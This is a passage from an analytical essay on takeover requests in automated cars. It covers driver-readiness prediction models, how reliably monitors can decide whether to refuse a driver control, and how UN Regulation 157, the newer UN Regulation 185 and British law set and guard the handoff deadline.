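A good prediction of takeover time would help considerably. Suppose it explains half the variance in the logarithm of takeover time, which reduces the residual sigma from 0.6 to 0.42, and the car waits four times the predicted time. The median window is still ten seconds, but it is longer for drivers predicted to be slower. The share of drivers who respond too late falls from 1.0 per cent to 0.05 per cent. Including drivers who never respond, the total falls from 1.5 per cent to 0.55 per cent, and almost all of those remaining are drivers who never respond, whom no window could help.

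A bad prediction removes most of the benefit of a longer deadline. If the car expects a drowsy driver to take 2.5 seconds when drivers in that state take a median of five, it still waits ten seconds. About 5 per cent of such drivers will be late, nearly a hundred times the share when the prediction is sound. Accurate predictions also matter most for drowsy drivers.

The driver needs the buffer to steer around the hazard, but Liang and colleagues' review also presents those seconds as protection against prediction errors and a way to relieve time pressure. Under the rule from the Delft experiment, a driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.5 seconds gets a budget of 8.85 seconds. If this driver actually takes six seconds, 2.85 seconds remain for the manoeuvre, which is less than the four seconds the driver at the roadworks needed.

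The rule also leaves no distance for the car to stop. At 100 km/h, the speed in the Delft simulator, braking at 4 metres per second squared uses up 3.5 seconds of the time budget. For the driver with the 2.5-second prediction, the car would have to start braking 5.4 seconds after the request. With the remaining sigma of 0.42, about 3.5 per cent of such drivers would not have taken over by then. A driver with a five-second prediction gets 10.3 seconds, so braking must start after 6.8. By then, 23 per cent of these drivers would not have taken over, and the car would stop even though they were on the way to doing so.

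The slower driver does worse partly because the rule's buffer shrinks above three seconds. In the review, the same three researchers argue instead that drivers who take longer to resume control typically need a larger buffer. This seems right for safety, since slower groups of drivers also vary more. A buffer proportional to the predicted time would suit them better than a fixed number of seconds.

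The car can give a driver more time only by requesting a takeover earlier, which requires detecting the problem earlier. At 130 km/h, a hazard 200 metres away allows 5.5 seconds in total, even if the system predicts that the driver needs longer. Liang and colleagues accept this limit and intend their framework mainly for situations that are not time-critical. If another car suddenly cuts in, they think the system should immediately issue the request or take evasive action.

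It is also unclear how well a car could make the prediction. The review rates steering and pedal sensors as widely validated, while wearable heart-rate monitors are prone to noise. It is inconsistent about cameras that track the driver's gaze. Its text describes visual attention as a consistently validated predictor, but its table rates it as only "emerging". Liang and colleagues recommend that cars present a time budget to the driver as an uncertain estimate. They also expect that, when crashes lead to disputes, courts would have to use the car's recorded data to decide whether the system allowed too little time or the driver responded too slowly.

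An overoptimistic prediction usually causes an unnecessary stop if the car has a safe default, but it can leave the car with no driver if there is none. A model trained only on people who took over will also predict a takeover time for someone who is unconscious, because its training data includes no case without one. If a camera shows that the driver's eyes have been shut for a minute, the car should not extend the deadline. At 130 km/h, it would travel 361 metres during a ten-second wait for that driver, when it could already have been slowing down.

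## What can a guard check, and how reliably?

Switches, a steering sensor and perhaps a camera give a car only indirect evidence of whether its driver is ready. Its designers have to choose which readings are enough for the car to release control.

### From a button press to understanding

The table lists five conditions a guard could require, from weakest to strongest.

| Condition | What the car senses | What it proves | How it can be wrong |
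|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | A switch closing | Someone is awake and knows where the button is | The driver presses out of habit without looking up |
| Hands on the wheel | Touch on the rim, or a slight twist of the steering column | Someone could steer at once | The driver is daydreaming, or has hung a weight on the rim |
| Eyes on the road | Head and eye direction, from a camera | The driver is facing the hazard | The driver looks without taking anything in, or sunglasses defeat the camera |
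| Deliberate and sensible input | Steering and pedal movements, compared with the free space around the car | The driver is acting, and the action suits the road | The driver guessed well, or the car has misjudged which space is free |
| Understanding | Glances to the hazard and the mirrors, or an answer to a question | The driver probably knows what is happening | The glances are habit, or the question uses up the time |

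A button press proves very little, but researchers often treat it as the takeover. In *DeepTake*, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2020) asked participants to press two buttons on the steering wheel at the same time, which at least occupies both hands. In *Towards Safer Automated Driving*, Kim and Jo (2026) used one button beside the wheel, which a driver could press while still holding a phone in the other hand.

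Holding the wheel is better evidence, but the eleven Tesla drivers discussed earlier would have passed that test. A camera might have caught some of them. However, Kim and Jo recruited 46 people for a simulator with two infrared eye-tracking cameras and had to exclude 15 because the eye tracking failed. If a production car had the same trouble, its designers would have to either treat the drivers it couldn't track as unready, which would lock out many capable people, or treat them as ready, which would remove the check. Even a perfect camera can't detect whether a driver facing the road is daydreaming, as Casner's pilots sometimes were.

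A panicked swerve easily passes the usual thresholds for a deliberate input, so the guard also has to check where the input would send the car. This is hard to do in time. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Context Dominates* that steering and pedal signals typically describe what drivers do after they have regained control. A car with fully electronic steering could measure the driver's steering for half a second before acting on it, but the driver might mistake the delay for a fault.

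A driver's understanding of the surroundings is the hardest thing for a guard to check. In a simulator, experimenters can stop the scene and ask participants what is around them, which is impossible on a motorway. The Delft researchers found that takeover time depends strongly on "perceived spare capacity", or how well drivers felt they could handle the takeover. Kim and Jo object that the researchers measured this by questionnaire after the takeover, so a car could not use it beforehand.

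A guard could instead require the driver to check the mirror and look over their shoulder. Few of Gold's drivers looked over their shoulder, so a guard that required both would have refused control to most of those who avoided the crash. Making both checks would also have taken them longer, and they had little time to spare.

### Is this a good moment?

A guard can also check the state of the car, which sensors measure more reliably than the state of the driver. It could block a transfer in the middle of a lane change or while the tyres are close to losing grip. A driver who takes over halfway through a lane change gets a car pointing across the lane line and may not know whether it was leaving the lane or returning to it. In a bend, the automation holds the wheel at an angle, and the wheel would start to straighten if the automation released it before the driver had a firm grip.

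Waiting for a better moment to hand over control brings the car closer to the hazard. A four-second lane change at 120 km/h takes 133 metres, and the car at the roadworks had enough road for that. If the hazard were 200 metres ahead, the car would have only 67 metres left in which to stop.

Forbidding transfers near the vehicle's limits creates a harder problem, because being near those limits is often why the automation needs help, as it was on the Comair flight. This condition works only if the automation can move away from the limit first, for example by slowing down before a bend, or if the designers make it request help earlier.

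In a simulator, Azimi and colleagues presented drivers with either a pedestrian or a crash scene while they did nothing else, held a conversation or performed a memory task. The type of hazard affected the takeover most. Drivers responded faster and more steadily to the crash scene, and their manoeuvres around the pedestrian were longer and more variable. The tasks had smaller effects on how they handled the car, possibly because none involved holding a phone. Still, a guard that monitors only the driver could miss much of what makes a takeover difficult.

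### Predicting the takeover

If a car could predict how its driver would respond, it could use that prediction before issuing a request. DeepTake is a neural network that tries to do this. It came out of Safe-SCAD, a project on keeping drivers attentive whose partners were the universities of Virginia and York and Carnegie Mellon University. From the ten seconds of data before a takeover request, DeepTake predicts whether the driver will respond, how quickly and how well. Its inputs are:

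- gaze, pupil size and how long the eyes rest on each object, from eye-tracking glasses;
- variation in the heartbeat and sweat on the skin, from a wearable sensor;
- the driver's other activity, such as talking, using a phone, reading or doing arithmetic;
- the car's speed, lane position, steering, pedals and distance to the hazard;
- the driver's gender and answers to questionnaires about workload and stress.

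Pakdamanian and colleagues recruited 20 people aged 18 to 30 and excluded three because of missing data. The simulator was a game-style steering wheel in front of a 30-inch monitor. The remaining 17 participants each went through 45 events, for a total of 765. The researchers report about two million observations because each event contributes 2,560 sensor readings, but the number of takeovers matters more for judging how well the model will generalise.

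DeepTake, a neural network, was 96 per cent accurate at predicting whether people would respond. It was 93 per cent accurate at sorting takeover times into three bands (under 2.6 seconds, 2.6 to 6.1 seconds, and longer), and 83 per cent accurate at sorting takeover quality into three bands, based on how far the car moved sideways. The best of six simpler models scored 92, 73 and 82 per cent on the same tasks, so DeepTake's clear advantage was in predicting takeover time. Its accuracy at predicting time fell to 77 per cent when there were five bands instead of three.

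These results don't show that DeepTake can recognise an unready driver. Six of the 15 events in each set were false alarms, so a driver who looked up, saw an empty road and went back to their phone without pressing anything had responded sensibly. A model can also have high overall accuracy while making the most dangerous mistakes. If 95 of every 100 drivers respond, a model that always predicts a response is 95 per cent accurate but never identifies the five who don't.

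Takeover speed had no significant effect on takeover quality in this experiment, so a guard that predicted takeover time perfectly would still have incomplete evidence. Pakdamanian and colleagues acknowledge that the simple simulator may have affected how people behaved, and that a version for real roads should drop the questionnaires.

The researchers proposed using the predictions to warn drivers, not to refuse them control. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues suggest that if the predicted takeover time is longer than the warning the car can give, the car should tell the driver to engage less with the other task. The University of York's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)* describes a prototype that issues visual, audible and vibrating alerts when attention falls too low. Its controller is designed to allow for the network's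 errors, and York calls the result a proof of concept. An unnecessary alert does less harm than an unnecessary refusal, although Pakdamanian and colleagues warn that frequent alarms can startle drivers and add to their stress.

Kim and Jo used a more demanding test. They trained their model on 25 people, tested it on a 26th, and repeated this until they had tested it on everyone. Each participant took over three times, after texting, drinking water or watching the traffic. The model had to identify takeovers that took longer than four seconds, the point at which UN rules require a car to escalate its request. Its inputs included the driver's task, where the driver had been looking, and the driver's age and answers to a questionnaire on driving habits.

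Of the 78 takeovers, 25 took longer than four seconds. The model was 77 per cent accurate, compared with 68 per cent for always predicting a quick takeover. The reported precision and recall imply that it caught 17 of the 25 slow takeovers and wrongly flagged 10 of the 53 quick ones. These results probably overstate the model's performance, because Kim and Jo tried 21 sets of inputs on the same people and reported the best.

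A version that used only the driver's prior activity caught 23 of the 25 slow takeovers but also falsely flagged 28 others. It flagged 51 takeovers in total, and drivers had been texting or drinking before 52, so it seems to have learned little more than to flag anyone who was busy. Being busy is a good reason to issue the request earlier, though not to refuse the driver control. The car may not need a heart-rate sensor to time the request this way.

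### Monitors on real roads

Wearable sensors are impractical for ordinary drivers, so other researchers rely on cameras. *Driver-Net* (2025) combines several cameras to judge whether a driver is ready, so that the car can begin a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver is not. Physiological sensors could still detect what a camera misses, such as stress in a driver who looks calm. But in Azimi and colleagues' experiment, measures of internal state such as skin conductance, heart rhythm and brain activity varied less consistently than a designer would want.

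Evidence from real roads is scarcer. *TriDrive* (2026) presents a system that models the driver, the car and the road together. In September 2026, its developers compared it with the driver monitor in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Fourteen people drove their own cars with both, without knowing which was which, and answered questionnaires. The recordings total 8.4 hours, and an experimenter always sat in the passenger seat. A trial like this can show which monitor people find less irritating, but it is too short to show how often either would miss a dangerous lapse, especially as few drivers would fall asleep with an experimenter beside them.

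The best-documented failures of camera monitoring are the two fatal Ford crashes. Shepardson reports the NTSB's conclusion that Ford's monitor does not effectively address distraction and disengagement. We can't calculate an error rate from two crashes, because nobody has counted the lapses that the monitor caught. But even rare errors matter when a system is used this widely. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers covered that distance in five years. A monitor that missed one dangerous lapse in every 100,000 miles would have missed 10,000 in that time.

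### Twenty unready people in a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people take the wheel after a takeover request, and 20 of them are unready. The car's monitor detects 90 per cent of the unready people and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the ready ones. These rates are invented and are better than those of Kim and Jo's model.

| | Ready | Unready | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car gives control | 931 | 2 | 933 |
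| Car refuses | 49 | 18 | 67 |
| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

The guard cuts the number of unready people in control from 20 to two. But it also refuses 49 people who could have driven safely, so only 18 of its 67 refusals, or 27 per cent, are correct. This share is low because ready people outnumber unready ones by 49 to one, not because the monitor is unusually bad. With so many ready people, a small error rate among them produces more refusals than a high success rate among unready people.

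If 200 of the 1,000 were unready, perhaps because it was four in the morning, the same monitor would be right in 180 of 220 refusals, or 82 per cent. A refusal is therefore more trustworthy when there are other reasons to think the driver is unready, such as a long drive at night. If 20 people were unready again, but the monitor had error rates like those of Kim and Jo's model, the guard would refuse about 14 unready people and 185 ready ones. This comparison is rough because their model was meant to identify slow drivers, who may still be capable.

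Whether 49 wrong refusals are too many depends on how much harm a refusal does. The guard is worth having if letting an unready person drive is more than 2.7 times as harmful as refusing a ready one (49 divided by 18). If a refusal only keeps the automation driving for one more second on a clear road, it does little harm and the ratio is well above 2.7. If the driver is swerving around something the car has not detected, refusing could be as harmful as letting an unready person drive.

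Checking again before refusing would reduce the number of ready people the car refuses. If the second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, the car would refuse about two ready people and 16 unready ones, but it would give control to about four unready people instead of two. In practice the errors would not be independent, because sunglasses that cause an error in the first check will also cause one a second later.

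The second check is better if it uses different evidence. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026) describes a monitor with a fast model that uses video, heart rate and skin signals. The system can accept the fast model's answer, withhold judgement and warn the driver, or use a slower model to verify or replace the answer. The paper counts unsafe misses separately, which is more useful for a guard than overall accuracy. But the slower check takes time, and the monitor estimates how demanding the driver's situation is, not whether they are ready to drive.

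Wrong refusals may also affect how people treat later ones. *Evaluating Driver Perceptions of Integrated Safety Monitoring Systems* (2025), a survey about alcohol and distraction monitors, found that people preferred low false alarm rates but tolerated higher ones if they trusted the system. People with more trust were also more willing to change their driving in response to warnings. Drivers would probably stop trusting a guard that is wrong in nearly three out of four refusals and start looking for ways around it.

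### Should a car be able to refuse its driver?

Some of the 49 ready people may have taken the wheel because they saw something the car had not detected. The car requested help because it had reached its limits, so it is poorly equipped to overrule the person who responds. If a sensor fault caused both the request for help and the refusal to hand over control, the guard would lock a capable driver out of a car that could no longer drive itself. This is a serious objection to guards, and better monitoring would reduce the problem but not remove it.

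The objection does not apply when nobody responds, because a guard that keeps the automation running is then not denying anyone control. So designers can require strong evidence before the automation gives up control on its own, and much weaker evidence when a person takes hold of the wheel and steers.

Accepting every input is also dangerous. In Katy, Texas, a Tesla driver overrode the automation by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent, and the car hit a house, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026).

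One compromise is to refuse only when the monitor is almost certain. Suppose a stricter threshold reduces wrong refusals to 0.5 per cent of ready people but detects only half of the unready people. The car then refuses about five ready people and ten unready ones, so two thirds of its refusals are right. But it also gives control to ten unready people instead of two.

Gradual transfer avoids a flat refusal. The car blends the two steering commands:

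steering angle = (1 − *w*) × automation's angle + *w* × driver's angle

The driver's share of the steering, *w*, rises from 0 to 1 over a few seconds, and the car can raise it more slowly if the driver's steering is erratic. *Shared Control Framework and Application for European Research Projects* describes this smooth, progressive return of control as one aim of European research on shared steering. But gradual transfer weakens correct inputs as well as bad ones. If *w* rises steadily over three seconds, a driver who turns the wheel sharply after one second gets only a third of the swerve they wanted, because the automation still has two-thirds of the steering. Gradual transfer also needs automation that still works, and the driver may not know how much of the steering is theirs during those few seconds.

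Designers could also give the driver an override that always works, such as pressing two buttons on the wheel while steering. This protects a ready driver whom the monitor wrongly classes as unready, but someone who is drunk or panicking can use it too. A ready driver also has to remember it and spend perhaps a second on it in an emergency. The gesture should be one people rarely make by mistake. Flooring the accelerator is a bad choice because drivers who confuse the pedals do that when they want to stop.

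The narrowest rule is to refuse an input only if it would cause a collision. The car would let a sleepy-looking driver steer into an empty lane, but not into a lorry. This leaves the most authority with the driver and doesn't require judging the driver's state of mind. But it relies on the car's perception of its surroundings, which may be what has failed. A car that mistakes a shadow for a barrier could block the driver's only escape route. The rule would also give control to an unready driver who grasps the wheel at the roadworks and holds it straight, because that input doesn't look dangerous until the car is too close to the cones to stop.

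## How do the rules for automated cars bound and guard the handoff?

UN Regulation 157 allows a car to weaken or block a driver's input if that input would cause a collision. This is the narrowest of the refusals just described. The regulation also sets times for the takeover request, defines an attentive driver and requires a controlled stop if nobody responds. As an engineering design, it combines a deadline, a guard and a safe default.

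UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway at level 3. The first version took effect in January 2021 and limited these systems to 60 km/h. A revision in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h for cars that can change lanes automatically during a minimum risk manoeuvre. The United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States or China.

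The times and conditions below come from the March 2023 text of the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). The UN has since circulated seven notices of amendments, the latest two in January 2026, so anyone building a car to these rules should check the figures against those notices.

### Before anything goes wrong

The driver has to switch the system on deliberately. Even then, the car must refuse unless all of these conditions hold:

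- The driver is in the seat, wearing the belt and available to take over.
- The car has passed its own checks, has no fault that affects safe operation, and has a working data recorder.
- The weather and the road are suitable.
- The road bars pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

These conditions guard the handoff from driver to car. If any of them stops being true during the drive, the car must normally issue a takeover request at once.

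A driver can be "available" without being attentive, for example while watching a film on the car's screen, which the automation is meant to allow. The car judges availability from signs such as blinking, conscious movements of the head or body, or the use of a control that only the driver can reach. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two different signs within the last 30 seconds. It then gives a distinctive warning, and if the driver does not react within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. Leaving the seat for more than a second, or unbuckling the belt, also triggers a request.

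The table shows the slowest sequence these rules permit when a driver nods off at 130 km/h, assuming the car holds its speed until it begins to stop and begins to stop as soon as the rules allow.

| Time since the last signs of availability | Distance travelled | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 1.1 km | The car treats the driver as unavailable and gives a warning |
| 45 s | 1.6 km | The car issues a takeover request |
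| 49 s | 1.8 km | The car escalates the request |
| 55 s | 2.0 km | The car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre |
| 64 s | 2.1 km | The car comes to a standstill |

Two kilometres is a long way to carry a sleeping driver, but the automation works normally throughout and would have to brake for an obstacle. Manufacturers can choose shorter intervals, and must justify whatever interval they choose with documented evidence. The check can detect that the driver is unavailable before the car needs them to take over. The Teslas and Fords described earlier needed this kind of check.

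The signs of availability are basic, and someone who is drunk can still blink and turn their head. These signs also don't show how quickly or how well the person would take over, so the regulation needs a second test for the takeover itself.

### Ten seconds is a minimum

Suppose the car approaching the roadworks follows Regulation 157. When it issues the request, it must give a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. It must also shut off any films, games or other activities on its own screens. This doesn't stop messages on the driver's phone, even though handheld devices delay takeovers far more than fixed screens do.

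The car keeps driving. Within four seconds of the request it must escalate the warning, adding a vibration or a similar physical signal unless it is stationary, and it must keep the warning at that level until the request ends. It may slow down to stay safe. It may not stop altogether unless the situation requires it, for example because something is blocking the road. (There is a minor exception for jolts of the brakes at very low speed.)

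If the driver has not responded after ten seconds, the car can begin a minimum risk manoeuvre. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared. It may brake harder for very short periods, for instance to jolt the driver alert.

The car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop. The driver can still take over while it is stopping, so a handoff can still succeed after more than ten seconds, for example 15 seconds after the request. If the driver never responds, the automation remains in control until the car is stationary.

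The ten-second minimum gives slow drivers time to take over and protects following traffic from stops that another second or two would have prevented. It works much less well when the driver is asleep. The car must wait ten seconds even if it issued the request because it had already detected that the driver was unavailable, though it can slow down in the meantime.

### Where the upper limit comes from

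The regulation sets no general maximum for the reversion window, but it limits the window indirectly for a *planned event*, which is one known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the car's route. The car must issue the request early enough that, if the driver never responds, the minimum risk manoeuvre ends before the car reaches the event.

For example, if the car issues its request one kilometre before the exit at 130 km/h and needs 163 metres to stop, 837 metres remain for waiting, which gives a window of at most about 23 seconds. A manufacturer who wants a longer window or gentler braking has to make the request earlier.

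For an *unplanned event*, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The regulation sets no minimum lead time for these requests, since early warning of an event like a falling load can't be guaranteed.

A separate duty protects the road crew by requiring the car to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which the system operates. This duty continues during the takeover request. A car that first sees the cones from 200 metres away at 130 km/h would have to start braking almost immediately, with most of the driver's ten seconds still left. Because the car can brake during those ten seconds, the hazard does not have to be ten seconds away when the request begins. The manufacturer must also declare the system's maximum speed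 based on how far ahead its sensors can detect things.

The regulation sets stricter requirements when a collision is imminent, which it defines as one that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot avoid. The car must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or steering around the obstacle, and it can delay handing over control until the danger has passed. Uber's test car in Tempe did nearly the reverse when it held back its braking for a second.

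In the remaining events, such as thickening fog or fading lane markings, the car has no obstacle to stop for. It issues its request and adjusts its speed to the conditions, and ten seconds later it may begin to stop. The paragraph on the deadline sets only the earliest time for this, so a car that waited 25 seconds would still comply with it. The rules also set no maximum duration for the manoeuvre, and they limit how hard the car may brake without requiring a minimum.

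There is a reasonable case for leaving this open, because a fixed limit could force the car to stop in a tunnel when there was a hard shoulder 600 metres further on. The regulation's general requirement that the car be free of unreasonable risk would presumably rule out an absurdly long wait. But nobody can calculate from the regulation how long a car could continue through fog without a driver, because that depends on what each manufacturer persuades the approval authority to accept.

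### What counts as taking over

During a takeover request or a minimum risk manoeuvre, the car can release control to a driver who has taken hold of the wheel only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive. The driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, are looking at the mirrors, or have their head turned mainly towards the driving task.

There are other ways to take over, and most of them require more action but less proof of attention.

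| What the driver does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Holds the wheel while looking at a phone | The car keeps control |
| Holds the wheel and looks at the road | The driver gets control |
| Steers with enough force for long enough | The driver gets control |
| Holds the wheel and overrides the car by braking or accelerating | The driver gets control |
| Brakes hard without holding the wheel | The car slows but continues to steer |
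| Uses the off switch | The driver gets control if the design ensures that they are steering |

The required steering force and duration must depend partly on whether the driver is attentive, so the car can require a firmer turn from someone looking away. This condition does not apply to a driver who brakes while holding the wheel. The United Nations text is also inconsistent about the off switch. The paragraph on the deadline includes it as a valid response to a takeover request, but the paragraph listing ways to end automation during a request omits it.

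The approach is sensible overall, because a driver who steers or brakes has done more than grip the wheel. But the guard cannot stop every unready driver from taking control. Someone who wakes in a panic and brakes with one hand on the wheel gets control without having looked at anything, and an awake but inattentive driver could satisfy the guard by facing forwards.

Pressing a pedal can also start a handoff without completing it. If the driver presses the accelerator or brake firmly enough to seem deliberate, the car must immediately issue a takeover request. Firm use of the indicator has the same effect. A driver who pressed the accelerator without holding the wheel would therefore get a warning while the car kept steering. This would help protect against the sort of confusion that the Tesla driver in Katy described, although he might also have been holding the wheel.

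When the driver takes over, the car may not switch automatically to another system that continuously controls steering or speed. This avoids the divided control that troubled Casner's pilots. A steering aid may still fade out gradually while the driver gets used to the wheel, and emergency braking and stability control must stay on.

### When the car is the problem

A car that requests a takeover because it is failing may not be able to keep driving for another ten seconds. The regulation therefore separates ordinary failures from severe ones.

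An ordinary failure, such as the loss of one sensor, triggers an immediate takeover request, but the car must still give the driver at least ten seconds to respond. In practice, the car needs enough spare sensors and computing power to keep driving for that time and then stop.

A severe failure of the automation is a very unlikely fault in an essential component, such as an electronic control unit. A severe vehicle failure would also hamper a human driver, as a loss of power, a brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure would. In either case the car may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre immediately and brake harder than usual. The manufacturer can also use different rules for releasing control and for responding to the driver's inputs. The car may no longer be able to meet the regulation's normal requirements, so it only has to try to enable a safe handoff.

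This is the weakest part of the guard, and no wording could strengthen it much, because a car that has lost power may be unable to reach a safe state. However, the regulation requires manufacturers to declare in advance which failures will lead to an immediate stop, and approval engineers must assess the alternative strategies. That should make it harder to apply the exception too broadly after a crash.

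The minimum risk manoeuvre ends when the car is stationary or the driver takes over. The automation then switches off and stays off until the next engine start. A driver who responds nine seconds after the request can turn the system back on as soon as conditions allow. But one who responds at 11 seconds, just after the car has begun to slow, has to drive manually until they stop and restart the engine. This gives drivers a reason to answer promptly. It also prevents someone who has slept through a request from waking on the hard shoulder, turning the system back on with a button and going back to sleep. Restarting the engine takes some deliberate effort, though it is poor evidence that a person is fit to drive.

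### Few cars to learn from

Ordinary drivers have had little chance to use cars covered by these rules. Honda leased 100 cars with a traffic-jam system in Japan from March 2021. Mercedes-Benz received the first approval under Regulation 157 that December, and put its Drive Pilot system on sale in Germany in May 2022. BMW offered a similar system on its 7 Series from 2024. All three systems were at first limited to low speeds. Mercedes later raised its limit to 95 km/h, well below the 130 km/h the regulation allows.

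The market then seems to have shrunk. In January 2026, the German press reported that Mercedes was dropping Drive Pilot from the revised S-Class because of high costs and weak demand. Option lists vary by model year and country, so this history does not establish which systems a buyer can still order in late 2026. But if the market has shrunk, public crash records will probably remain too sparse for some time to show whether ten seconds was a good choice.

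### The new global rules

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved its first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules cover many more kinds of vehicle and journey than Regulation 157 does. One text, Regulation 185, is mainly for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for countries that certify vehicles in other ways. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) dates its adoption to 24 June.

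Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. It will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

Both texts divide automated driving features into two groups. One group relies on a *fallback user*, a person who must take over when the car requests it. The other must work without one, even if someone is in the driving seat. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, describes a guarded deadline for the first group. The car must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control, and if the user is unavailable or doesn't respond, it must bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition*.

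Users count as ready to take over if they are "suitably engaged". This includes touching the steering wheel and, according to a summary of late drafting changes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), looking at the area relevant to driving. The test is similar to the hand-and-eyes test in Regulation 157.

The new texts appear to drop the fixed times. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must demonstrate that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this in a documented *safety case*, a set of claims with arguments and evidence for each. Later proposals to amend the handoff provisions refer to "the time available for transition" and to an "expected time" for the user to respond, but give no number of seconds. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposed annex entry for the global regulation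 that again sets the deceleration during a fallback at 4 metres per second squared.

Dropping the universal ten-second minimum lets a manufacturer give a driver longer before a planned exit and less time when a camera shows that the driver is unconscious, provided the safety case supports both. The adaptive time budgets that Liang and colleagues propose would fit this approach better than they would fit a fixed minimum. The rules may still limit how a car adapts, because Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that they do not allow software to change its driving behaviour by learning in the car. A car could probably use a fixed model to predict its driver's takeover time, but a model that kept retraining on its driver's data might not be allowed.

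However, drivers can no longer count on a minimum takeover time in every make of car. A safety case based on average takeover times from alert volunteers could also look convincing while allowing too little time for the drivers who need it most. Manufacturers will have to report critical events after sale, so some of these mistakes should come to light, but only after customers have been exposed to them.

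### Where may the car come to rest?

A minimum risk manoeuvre is the process of bringing the car to a mitigated risk condition, the state in which it ends up. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the car should then be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and possibly with its hazard lights flashing. It could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. The regulation specifies when the car must reach such a condition, but not how it should get there or in which of these places it should stop.

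The choice matters because a car stopped in a live lane is much more dangerous than one in a car park. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) identified a related ambiguity in the older term "minimal risk condition", as used in the SAE's levels of automation. The term could mean the safest state the car's automation can reach, or the safest state one should expect given the road and the rest of the vehicle. If there is an empty shoulder but the automation cannot change lanes, stopping in the lane meets only the first standard.

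Regulation 157 is closer to the first. It calls for the greatest reduction of risk achievable in the circumstances, including system failures. It requires a lane change to reach a better stopping place only if the car is capable of one, but systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes. This removes the worst version of the problem at the speeds where it would do the most harm.

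SAE International argued in April 2026 that, under the new rules, features must aim for a safe and lawful stopping place after leaving the conditions they were designed for, whether or not they have a fallback user. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) presents this as a correction to draft guidance that had allowed a lower standard for features without a fallback user. The guidance is still a draft, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 for its possible adoption.

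### Repairs already under discussion

In September 2026, before Regulation 185 had come into force, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the road-safety group ETSC proposed changes to its handoff provisions and those of the global regulation. They submitted the proposals for a meeting in Sydney on 6–9 October, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Several would restore in general terms what Regulation 157 already specifies.

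| Issue | Regulation 157 | September 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is ready when time runs out | Minimum risk manoeuvre | End the handoff, go to a mitigated risk condition and tell the user why |
| The driver is slow to respond | Escalate within four seconds | Escalate if the user has not re-engaged within an expected time |
| Films and games | Stop those on the car's screens at the request | Stop those the car provides when the handoff begins |
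| Evidence of readiness | Hand on the wheel and attention, or a deliberate input | Able to reach the controls, looking at relevant areas, and responding appropriately |
| Release of control | The driver takes over, with an optional fading steering aid | Gradual release, with the car able to take control back |

The proposal in the first row is the most important. AUTOCRYPT's summary suggests that an unanswered request already has to end in a mitigated risk condition, so the proposal may only spell out what happens to the unfinished handoff. But another proposal would explicitly require the car to fall back when there is too little time for a safe transition or when the car cannot complete one. Its stated purpose is to avoid handing control to an unprepared user. The proposers evidently thought that the adopted wording allowed an unguarded deadline.

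They would also treat requests from the driver differently from requests by the car. If the driver asks to take over but is not suitably engaged in time, the car could resume driving as before instead of stopping, which makes sense because the automation has not reached its limits. A separate change, for features without a fallback user, would let the car begin a handoff only if it judges the user available. A reader might take the present wording to mean that the car must begin one whenever the user asks.

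Allowing the car to take control back is more contentious. The car could rescue a driver who grasped the wheel and then drifted out of lane, but it could also overrule a driver who was right, as can happen whenever a car refuses to give up control. These are still proposals, and the working group that takes over the subject has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments.

### Can responsibility return to someone who is not ready?

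Vehicle regulations determine when the car releases the controls, but national law determines who is responsible for what happens next, and that responsibility can shift at a different moment.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the driving seat of such a car the *user-in-charge* and protects them from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. After a takeover request, that immunity can end when the transition period does, even if the user has not touched the wheel. A car that followed Regulation 157 would still be steering itself then, and perhaps braking to a stop, so the user could be answerable for the car before the guard's condition for handing over control had been met.

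The Act offers some protection against this by directing the government to set requirements aimed at giving the user enough time to prepare and take control, and at ensuring that the car can deal safely with a user who fails to do so. English criminal law also generally excuses a driver who collapses without warning, though not one who felt drowsy and kept driving. Even when a user loses immunity, a prosecutor still has to prove an offence. Compensation is a separate matter. Under an Act of 2018, the insurer pays when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself.

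There is a good argument for letting the driver's immunity end on a timer. If it lasted until the driver chose to take over, ignoring the request would be legally safer than trying to help.

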